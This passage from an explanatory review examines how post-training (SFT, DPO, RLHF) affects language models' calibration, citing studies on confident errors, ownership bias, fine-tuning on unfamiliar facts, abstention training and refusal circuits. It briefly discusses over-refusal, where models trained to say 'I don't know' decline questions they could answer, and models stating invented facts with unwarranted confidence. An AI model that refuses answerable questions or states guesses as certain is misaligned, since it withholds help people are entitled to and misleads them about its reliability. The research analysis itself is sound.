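These letter-based figures also may not measure what the paper describes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say they cover all four options, as OpenAI's do, but the Brier scores are too high for that. The squared errors for the four options add up to at most 1 on a question the model gets right and at most 2 on one it gets wrong. At Gemma 3 4B's accuracy of 58%, the average per option therefore cannot exceed (0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 2) / 4 ≈ 0.36, but the paper reports 0.42. The reported scores are consistent with a calculation on the top answer alone. The comparison between base and post-trained models still holds, but the values are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 0.074.

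The chat format also affects a model's confidence in an answer that is already in the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each possible answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. Models expressed more confidence in the answer when it was in the assistant's turn. On MMLU, the difference averaged 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. It also appeared on school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

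Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias*. They suggest that a model treats the presence of an answer in its own turn as evidence that it had good grounds for that answer. Sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) would be expected to have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because in the percentage test one prompt refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

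The finding suggests a simple remedy: show the model its answer as if the user had proposed it, then ask for a confidence rating. On MMLU, this lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. The ratings were still incoherent, however. A model's confidence in the four options of one question should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's. Ownership bias also cannot explain the higher ECE of letter probabilities, because the model has not yet given an answer when those are measured.

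### Confident errors on factual questions

Multiple-choice tests cannot show how confident a model is in an answer it generates itself. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked base and chat models 22,267 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers entities of varying popularity. They counted the wrong answers that a model gave with at least 95% confidence. Qwen3 8B placed the Battle of Waterloo in France with 98.9% confidence. Two annotators checked 500 such errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong answers, so faulty grading is not a serious worry.

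In all five model pairs, the chat version made at least ten times as many of these confident errors. The fourth column below, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of errors among all answers at 95% confidence or more:

| Base → chat | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
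| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

The headline multiples of 10 to 35 exaggerate the loss of reliability, because the chat models also gave many more right answers with high confidence. For a user who trusts only answers above the 95% mark, the share of those answers that are wrong would be three to ten times as high, which is still a severe deterioration. Checking whether repeated samples agree would not help this user much. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to questions that the models had answered wrongly with high confidence, Mistral 7B repeated the same wrong answer 68% of the time and Qwen3 8B 72%.

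The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points in these figures. That drop would make a model overconfident even if its confidence stayed the same. If all of the chat models' ECE is overconfidence, lower accuracy accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the increase in ECE, and higher confidence accounts for the rest.

The confidence value is also a problem because it is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the whole answer. If a model gives the first token of a three-token name 50% and the other two nearly 100%, it produces the name about half the time, but the geometric mean is 79%. If it is right in half of such cases, it is calibrated in the ordinary sense but 29 points overconfident by this formula. A three-token answer with a geometric mean of exactly 95% has a total probability of only 86%, so a 10% error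 rate among answers above the threshold need not mean much, although 25% clearly does. An ECE of 0.26 or 0.40 calculated this way is not comparable with one from multiple-choice letters. Base models reached 0.017 with the same formula, so the formula alone doesn't create the gap. It could still distort the comparison if the two versions write answers of different lengths, and the paper doesn't report lengths for its main result.

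The prompts differed as well. Base models saw an instruction to give only the name, followed by two solved examples, whereas chat models saw the instruction in their chat template without examples. Kadavath and colleagues had found that solved examples improve a base model's calibration, so the base models had an advantage. Huang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the format by giving three chat models a bare prompt with only the question:

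| Confident errors | Base model, two examples | Chat model, chat template | Chat model, bare question | Share of the rise that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

In their own counts, between half and 85% of the increase disappeared once the template was removed. This contradicts their conclusion that the change in weights accounts for the "vast majority" of the increase.

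The test doesn't establish the opposite conclusion either. Huang and colleagues say the bare prompt is identical to the base model's, but it lacks both the examples and the instruction to give only the name. Without that instruction, a chat model may well answer in a sentence, and its freely chosen words would pull the geometric mean below 95%. Huang and colleagues didn't test a chat model with exactly the base model's prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did run that comparison on MMLU, and about five sixths of the increase in ECE remained without the template. Their result is better evidence that the weights matter most, though it concerns choosing a letter rather than recalling a name.

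The paper's tables are also inconsistent with one another. In a breakdown by dataset, accuracy rises after post-training (for Mistral 7B, from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA), but in the main results it falls by more than 10 points on the two datasets combined. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B makes 38 confident errors in the main results, 23 in the breakdown and 63 in a comparison of training stages, supposedly on the same questions. Qwen3 8B's confident errors increase 35-fold in the main results, the most of any model, but only tenfold in the breakdown. These figures cannot all describe the same runs. Every version of the comparison shows a large increase in confident errors, so the direction looks reliable, but the exact multiples and any ranking of the models by them do not.

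### From SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning

To see which stage produces the confident errors, Huang and colleagues followed two model lineages whose developers released a checkpoint after each step. The cleaner of the two is the Tülu 3 version of Llama 3.1 8B, because its answers average between 2.5 and 3.5 tokens at every stage:

| Tülu 3 8B | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Entropy of the first token |
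|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 4.2% | 3.6 |
| After SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.8 |
| After DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.2 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.9 |

Each stage made the model's first token more predictable and added confident errors. SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, but DPO added the most, 363. The share of wrong answers in the third column, again calculated from the counts, grew more slowly than the number of errors because the number of confident right answers also grew. Huang and colleagues do not report accuracy or ECE by stage, so these figures do not show how calibration changed over the whole range of confidence.

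The other lineage starts from Mistral 7B and ends with Zephyr, a chat model trained with SFT and then DPO. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fall is an artefact of answer length. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, and ordinary variation in wording keeps the average probability of such sentences below the 95% threshold. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341). The DPO model's answers were longer still, at 29 to 41 tokens, so its count isn't comparable either.

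Huang and colleagues try to avoid the problem by looking only at the first token, whose entropy fell from 3.1 to 2.0 with SFT and to 0.7 with DPO. They treat this token as the model's choice of answer, which is reasonable when the answer is just a name. But if a model has learned to open with "The" or to repeat the question, its first token can be very predictable while the name that comes later is still quite uncertain.

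Other studies agree more about DPO than about SFT. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also reports significant overconfidence in a Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B after DPO, and Nakkiran and colleagues found the same in a version of Zephyr. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), SFT reduced Qwen3 4B's calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, while DPO and a reinforcement-learning method made its confidence less reliable. The SFT result seems to conflict with the fourfold increase in confident errors after SFT in the Tülu lineage, unless the effect of SFT depends on its data. Evidence on RLHF, the method behind the GPT-4 result, is also mixed, as Zhu and colleagues found that it did little harm.

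### Where the confidence appears in the network

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and only the last is meant to produce predictions. The *logit lens* applies the model's final decoding step to the activations at an earlier layer, which gives a provisional probability for every possible next token. Huang and colleagues used it on the first token of answers whose final confidence was at least 95%. They tracked the *logit margin*, the difference between the two highest raw token scores.

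In Mistral 7B, the margin stayed close to zero for about the first 26 of 32 layers, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. A margin of 4 makes the leading token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. The final answer usually became the leading candidate only at layer 27 or 28. Huang and colleagues infer from this that overconfidence arises in the late layers.

The data do not fully support this inference, because the late surge looks the same in base and chat models, and for right and wrong answers. In Mistral 7B, wrong answers became the leading candidate at layer 27.9 on average in the base version and at layer 28.4 in the chat version. This similarity follows from how the answers were selected, since any answer that ends with 95% confidence must have a large margin by the last layer. The analysis shows where strong confidence becomes visible, but not what post-training changed.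 The near-zero margins before that point may partly reflect the lens, which applies the final decoding step to earlier layers that were not trained to work with it.

In the same paper, Huang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the activations to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones. These reached an AUROC of about 0.74 at layer 8 and 0.75 to 0.77 at layer 16. The activations therefore contain some information about whether an answer is right well before the margin grows, although Huang and colleagues describe confident errors in the main text as giving no early warning. On TriviaQA, which covers well-known facts, the first token of the right answer was among the top five candidates in 46% of Mistral 7B's confident errors and 56% of Qwen3 8B's. On PopQA, which covers more obscure subjects, its median rank was 42 for Mistral and 16 for Qwen.

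### A limit on the preference margin

Huang and colleagues trace the growth of confidence to the objective of DPO and propose a modified version. For a question with a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss that DPO minimises is

$$L = -\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}.$$

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π_ref is the probability under the model from which training started, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Δ measures how far training has shifted probability from the rejected answer towards the preferred one. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which approaches zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so increasing Δ always lowers the loss.

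That result follows from calculus, but it doesn't imply Huang and colleagues' further claim that the first-token margin must also grow without limit for facts the model doesn't know. Training can also increase Δ by making the rejected answer less and less likely, without making the preferred one nearly certain. The theorem also doesn't show that training on one set of preference pairs must raise confidence on unrelated trivia questions.

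The proposed remedy, *bounded dynamic margin* DPO, replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling:

$$M_{\max} = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H/\ln|V|}.$$

*H* is the entropy of the starting model's first-token prediction and |*V*| is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once a pair's margin passes the ceiling, the slope is zero and the pair stops influencing the model. The ceiling is slightly lower where the starting model was uncertain. With Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and the main settings (*M*₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1), it is 3.8 at zero entropy, 3.5 at an entropy of 0.9 and 2.8 at an entropy of 3. In a pilot test with 2,000 questions and slightly different settings, standard DPO left 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling left 142 and the best entropy-dependent ceiling left 138, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a ceiling rather than from varying it with entropy.

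The advertised 35% reduction in confident errors comes from a stress test in which Huang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for ten passes through 3,000 preference pairs. After eight passes, the model trained with standard DPO made 2,409 confident errors and had an accuracy of 43.8%, while the one trained with the bounded version made 1,559 and had an accuracy of 47.6%. After one pass, the counts were 1,630 with standard DPO and 1,591 with the bounded version, a reduction of 2.4%. When training started from models that had only undergone SFT, one pass of the bounded version reduced confident errors by 5% for Mistral 7B and by 11%, from 102 to 91, for Llama 3 8B.

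Huang and colleagues also write that the bounded version ended with fewer confident errors than the "base" checkpoint, 1,480 against 1,615. That checkpoint is Mistral's Instruct model, which had already been post-trained. The real base model made 97 confident errors in the main results, so the bounded version made about 15 times as many. It kept further DPO from making an overconfident chat model much worse, but it did not restore the base model's calibration. The size of the benefit is hard to judge from the ECE values, because the standard DPO model with 1,630 confident errors has an ECE of 0.28 in one table and 0.38 in another.

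Raising β, which keeps the trained model closer to its starting point, is a simpler adjustment that may work nearly as well under ordinary conditions. With β at 0.2 instead of 0.1, one pass of standard DPO left 1,595 confident errors, compared with 1,593 for the bounded version at the same setting. Huang and colleagues tested the higher β for only one pass, so it is unclear whether it would also work over ten passes.

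## Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and applications

SFT minimises the same logarithmic loss as pre-training, so the argument for why base models are calibrated suggests that SFT should not harm calibration. The evidence so far is mixed. SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors in the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B, but it improved the calibration of Qwen3 4B. Much of the difference probably comes from the data.

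Pre-training uses so much text that the frequencies a model learns from it also hold for new text, but an SFT dataset is small enough to memorise. Suppose that after several passes over the data, a model gets every training question right but only 60% of new questions, and gives every answer 70% confidence. Raising its confidence to 99% cuts the average loss on the training questions from 0.36 to 0.01, but raises the loss on new questions from 0.70 to 1.85. Training minimises only the loss on the training questions, so it pushes the model towards overconfidence.

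Labelers who write demonstrations usually know the answer or have looked it up, so they have little reason to express doubt. A model trained to imitate them learns to sound unsure as often as they do, which may have little to do with how often the model is wrong.

### Repeated passes and uniform data

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open base model from Meta, on two instruction datasets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant. Alpaca contains 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations by volunteers, and the researchers used about 11,000 single exchanges in English from it. They cut the datasets to the same size, trained for three passes, and measured ECE on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

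Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm, and after one pass the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had learned to follow the question format. Further passes repeated the same small dataset and made calibration worse. By contrast, more pre-training steps, which brought new and varied text, generally improved the calibration of Pythia 1.4B, another open model, on the name task and MMLU.

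Zhu and colleagues also tried training only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which gave better calibration than full fine-tuning on all three tasks. Extra passes over the training data often changed the LoRA model's ECE by only about 0.001, while the fully fine-tuned model's calibration became visibly worse. (The other ECE values appear only as bars in a chart.) The adapter changed just two matrices in each attention layer, so the model presumably had less capacity to memorise the answers.

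Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity. When they mapped the answers by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters and OpenAssistant's spread out more evenly. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition, and comparing these two datasets cannot confirm it, because Alpaca's answers are also machine-written and OpenAssistant's human-written. Their finding that RLHF did little further harm also calls for caution, because they used LoRA for that stage too, started from a model that Alpaca had already made less calibrated, and had GPT-4 rank the answers instead of people.

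### Fine-tuning for one application

Fine-tuning for a single application, such as sorting news articles by topic, avoids some of these problems. The training examples resemble the inputs the model will later receive, and every answer comes from a short list of labels. *Know When You're Wrong* tested SFT, DPO and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO on the same training questions from seven benchmarks. Each run started from Qwen3 4B Instruct, a chat model already trained with reinforcement learning.

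Four of the benchmarks are classification or multiple-choice tasks. For these, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For mathematics and trivia, they used a version of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the possible replies.

| Average over seven benchmarks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
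| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

The classification results are the clearest evidence that SFT can calibrate a model for one application. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the starting model gave nearly 100% confidence to nine tenths of its answers. When these answers were grouped by confidence, the groups' accuracy ranged from 65% to almost 100%. SFT lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.013 on BoolQ and from 0.132 to 0.022 on the news-sorting task. On HellaSwag, it left the model slightly underconfident.

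For mathematics and trivia, the training data included the model's own right and wrong answers, each followed by the correct "Yes" or "No". The improvement in these two areas therefore shows that SFT can teach a model to judge its own answers, a task that ordinary demonstrations do not include.

The paper describes GRPO and DPO as degrading the reliability of confidence, but its table shows lower ECE after both, and only DPO reduced the average AUROC. If confidence stayed near 100%, the accuracy gains of 2.4 and 3.1 points would explain most of the 2.8- and 4.6-point declines in ECE. A fairer description is that these methods mostly failed to correct the model's existing overconfidence.

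The DPO result is also weak evidence about human preferences. On the classification tasks, each training pair consisted of the correct label and a randomly chosen wrong one. On mathematics and trivia questions, the rejected answer was an empty string. The experiment therefore compares loss functions and doesn't test the effect of any preference raters may have for confident prose.

The source of the demonstrations also affected accuracy. Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions in GSM8K reduced the model's accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model itself had written raised it to 94.6%.

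All the test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training data, so the results do not show how well the calibration transfers to other kinds of questions. A model fine-tuned on medical exam questions might be calibrated on similar exams but overconfident when a patient describes symptoms in everyday words. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar failure between trivia and arithmetic.

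### Demonstrations of unfamiliar facts

Several researchers had suspected that training a model on demonstrations containing facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They drew 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, as happened for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

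The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the dataset, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the dataset made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised the whole dataset, and including the unknown facts reduced its accuracy. When half the dataset was unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

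A linear regression summarises the relationship:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U.$$

*K* is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and *U* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts thus lowered accuracy about as much as learning known facts raised it. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of fact absent from the training data. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts answered 96% of the easiest questions correctly at the best stopping point but only 56% after 50 passes through the training data, even though the base model had reliably known these answers.

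Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose an explanation of what a model learns from such examples. If it cannot connect an unfamiliar question to the right answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. The best such blind guess is

$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

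where *s*ᵢ is the training answer to question *i* and 𝓛 is the loss. For SFT, *P*_unf is simply the distribution of answers among the unfamiliar training examples.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions after changing the unfamiliar ones so that half had the answer B and half had C. On new questions, the model's predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C as the questions became less familiar. When the training answers were spread evenly over the four letters, the predictions moved towards 25% each.

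A model that has no idea which of four options is correct should give each one 25%, so the even spread is well calibrated. Learning to guess therefore need not make token confidence too high. In free text, however, the model has to write one particular name. The reader doesn't see the name's low probability, and the model may state it as plainly as a fact it knows. Memorising through repeated passes is a separate problem, since it can raise the probabilities themselves.

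Newer experiments confirm that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does harm, but they complicate the explanation. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies to control exactly what a model knew. They first taught some of the biographies to Qwen2.5 1.5B and a few other models, then fine-tuned the models on questions about four attributes, such as a person's university. When all the training questions about one attribute were about people the model didn't know, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it did know. Even a few unknown examples severely reduced accuracy if the dataset contained no known examples of the same attribute.

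Dang and colleagues found that these models paid less attention to the person's name when they began to state the fact. Adding a few known examples near the end of training restored this attention and prevented many of the errors. Developers can use this method as an alternative to stopping training early or removing every unfamiliar fact, which is hard in long demonstrations.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the basic effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main setting, accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It did not fall when the training set contained only known facts. The researchers argue that the fall comes mainly from interference between similar names and less from learned guessing.

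They tested this by teaching models the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. After training on a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names, but by no more than 4 with the identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the base model's activations. If Bergadena and Milan have similar internal representations, an update that links Bergadena to Greece also raises the score of Greece as an answer about Milan.

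This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. A model could learn to guess when it sees a random identifier but not when it sees something that looks like a city name. Kaplan and colleagues also measured errors on facts the model had known well, while Kang and colleagues studied how models respond to unfamiliar questions. Both processes may occur in the same fine-tuning run.

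Kaplan and colleagues reduced the accuracy loss from 15 points to about 2 with *self-distillation*. They first trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalised later versions for departing from the copy's token probabilities. The method also worked on 15,000 Alpaca examples, where accuracy on known facts ended 1.7 points below its peak instead of 7.4. Since the penalty acts directly on probabilities, it might help preserve calibration too, but the experiments measured only accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues and Dang and colleagues also measured only accuracy, so their tests show that the models gave more wrong answers but not how confident the models were in them.

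### Teaching a model to abstain

If a model's responses to unfamiliar questions follow its training examples, developers can change the responses by changing the examples. In one dataset, Kang and colleagues gave "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar trivia questions. In another, they gave the same number of randomly chosen questions that answer. Only the first dataset produced a model that abstained more often as questions became less familiar. Expressions of doubt in the training data therefore have to match what the particular model doesn't know.

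Gekhman and colleagues made a similar change to their half-unknown dataset. The shares below, calculated from their accuracy and response rates, cover all the test questions:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know", best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Correct answer, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
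| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Abstention more than halved the number of wrong answers, and long training did much less damage. However, if both models do equally well on the questions the second one answers, about one in six of the second model's refusals at the best stopping point were on questions the first model got right.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) designed *R-Tuning* to teach a model to express doubt without withholding its answer. They had a base model answer every training question once, then added a question to each example asking whether the model was sure of its answer. The reply was "I am sure" if the base model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. Every example kept the correct answer, so the model still trained on unfamiliar facts. But it made only one pass, which, judging by the evidence from PaLM, leaves little time to memorise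 them.

Zhang and colleagues scored the models by average precision, which is calculated by ranking answers by confidence and averaging the accuracy above each threshold. For LLaMA-13B, R-Tuning raised this score from 64.1 to 77.3 on factual questions from domains outside the training set, and from 67.4 to 77.4 on MMLU subjects outside it. The benefit was less reliable in the smaller LLaMA-7B, whose score on the factual questions fell from 78.1 to 74.6. The researchers conclude that R-Tuning improves calibration, but average precision, like AUROC, does not measure calibration.

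In a variant of the method that needs no answer key for labeling, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and marked as unsure the half of the questions whose answers varied most. This generally gave higher scores than checking one answer against the key. A single answer is a crude test because a model may guess correctly or get something wrong that it usually knows.

Over-refusal is the main risk of training on "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces part of it to questions that have similar internal representations but different labels. If one question keeps its answer and a near-identical one is relabeled "I don't know", the model may learn to decline both.

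Some false answers are difficult to turn into refusals. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on real knowledge about the subject, such as giving the city where a politician worked as their birthplace, from errors that have no such basis. The researchers trained models to refuse on 1,000 examples of one kind of error, while keeping 1,000 correct answers unchanged. Models trained on errors without a basis in knowledge refused only 28% of the questions that led to knowledge-based errors. Training directly on knowledge-based errors raised this to just 33%. The internal representations of these errors vary with the subject, so the model has no consistent pattern to associate with refusal.

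### Recognising a name

Interpretability research suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain by using signals already present in the base model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the Gemma 2 models with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations into many directions, few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

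Across all four categories, some directions in the middle layers were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. The autoencoders had been fitted to the base model, but the directions also affected the chat model, which its developers had trained to decline some questions. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about a nonexistent player.

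These interventions were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so they show what the directions can do more clearly than what they normally do. In a second test, which is more informative about their normal role, the researchers changed the weights so that the model could no longer write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals dropped sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

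Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier chat model from Anthropic, appears to decline to answer by default. Features that respond to the assistant's turn activate features that represent being unable to answer, and a familiar name suppresses the second group. This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. For example, when asked for a paper by a researcher whose name it recognises, the model may invent a title. The knowledge-based errors that resist refusal training could have a similar cause, since the model recognises the subject in those cases too. However, this evidence comes from a few selected prompts on which the tracing method worked well.

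*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later study of ten chat models, found a different order of events, in which components that favour answering acted in earlier layers and components that favour abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the earlier components' effect. The study measured which way a model leaned by taking the highest score among tokens that could begin an answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that could begin an abstention. The sign of this difference matched the model's eventual behaviour 97.6% of the time. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

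The two accounts may be compatible because the studies used different questions. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that were unanswerable either because nobody knows the answer or because the accompanying text lacked the information needed. Many of these questions could still mention familiar people and places, which would suppress a default refusal that depends on whether the model recognises the names. All ten models in their study were instruction-tuned, so the results cannot show whether fine-tuning created the early push towards answering.

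*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing a harmful request share an internal commitment to refuse, and become clearly distinct only in the model's final layers. Safety training could therefore change how often a model says "I don't know", even if its examples contain no factual questions.

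## How preference optimisation concentrates probability, and how far this can be undone

SFT raises the probability of one example answer at a time, while preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to move probability from those raters reject towards those they prefer. The mathematics of RLHF and DPO shows how far this training should shift probability, and why the trained model can end up much more confident than either the original model or the raters.

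### How a reward changes a probability

Both methods usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model* of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r*, much like a chess player's rating, and assumes that raters prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\bigl(r(a) - r(b)\bigr),$$

where σ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, raters split evenly. If they differ by 1, 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 2, 88% do. In RLHF, the reward model learns these scores from the comparisons.

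Maximising the reward alone would have a drastic effect. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. A model trained only for the highest expected reward would give that answer every time, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, usually the SFT model from which training starts. The full objective is to maximise

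$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and grows as the trained model favours texts that the reference model finds unlikely. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

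$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. With this definition, the objective can be rewritten as β ln *Z* − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on the trained model, and it is at its best, zero, when π equals π*.

Training to the optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60% and answer B 40%, A's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, so A gets 92% and B gets 8%, whether or not A is true. If B's reward were higher by 1 instead, B would rise from 40% to 83%.

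The effect on calibration depends on what the reward favours. Suppose the reference model is calibrated on 100 questions like this one, so A is right 60 times. If the reward always favours A, the trained model answers A with 92% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. If the reward always favours the true answer, the trained model is right every time with an average confidence of 88%, which makes it slightly underconfident. Concentrating probability causes overconfidence only when the reward raises confidence more than its information about the truth justifies.

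*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites work showing that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference, which makes this comparison exact. The original model supplies the prior, and the factor exp(*r*/β) acts as the evidence. In the example, 92% would be calibrated if raters showed a preference of this size 7.4 times as often for right answers as for wrong ones. There is no reason to expect the factor to match the actual evidence, since developers choose β to get good text and the rewards also reflect tone, length and helpfulness.

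### Sharpening as a lower temperature

Some concentration is deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to repeat it in half its answers on the subject. For a question with a known answer, the ideal chat model would always give that answer. This makes the model's uncertainty harder to measure, because token and sampling confidence are based on the same probabilities.

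One particular kind of reward sharpens every answer in the same way. Suppose the reward rises with the logarithm of the original probability, so that *r*(*y*) = α ln π_ref(*y*) for some positive constant α. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Sampling from the reference model at temperature *T* gives probabilities proportional to π_ref(*y*)^(1/*T*), which match the trained model's when *T* = β/(α + β). If α equals β, the temperature is 0.5 and training squares the original probabilities before rescaling them. With two possible answers, a probability of 60% rises to 69%, and one of 90% rises to 99%. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy is unchanged while confidence grows.

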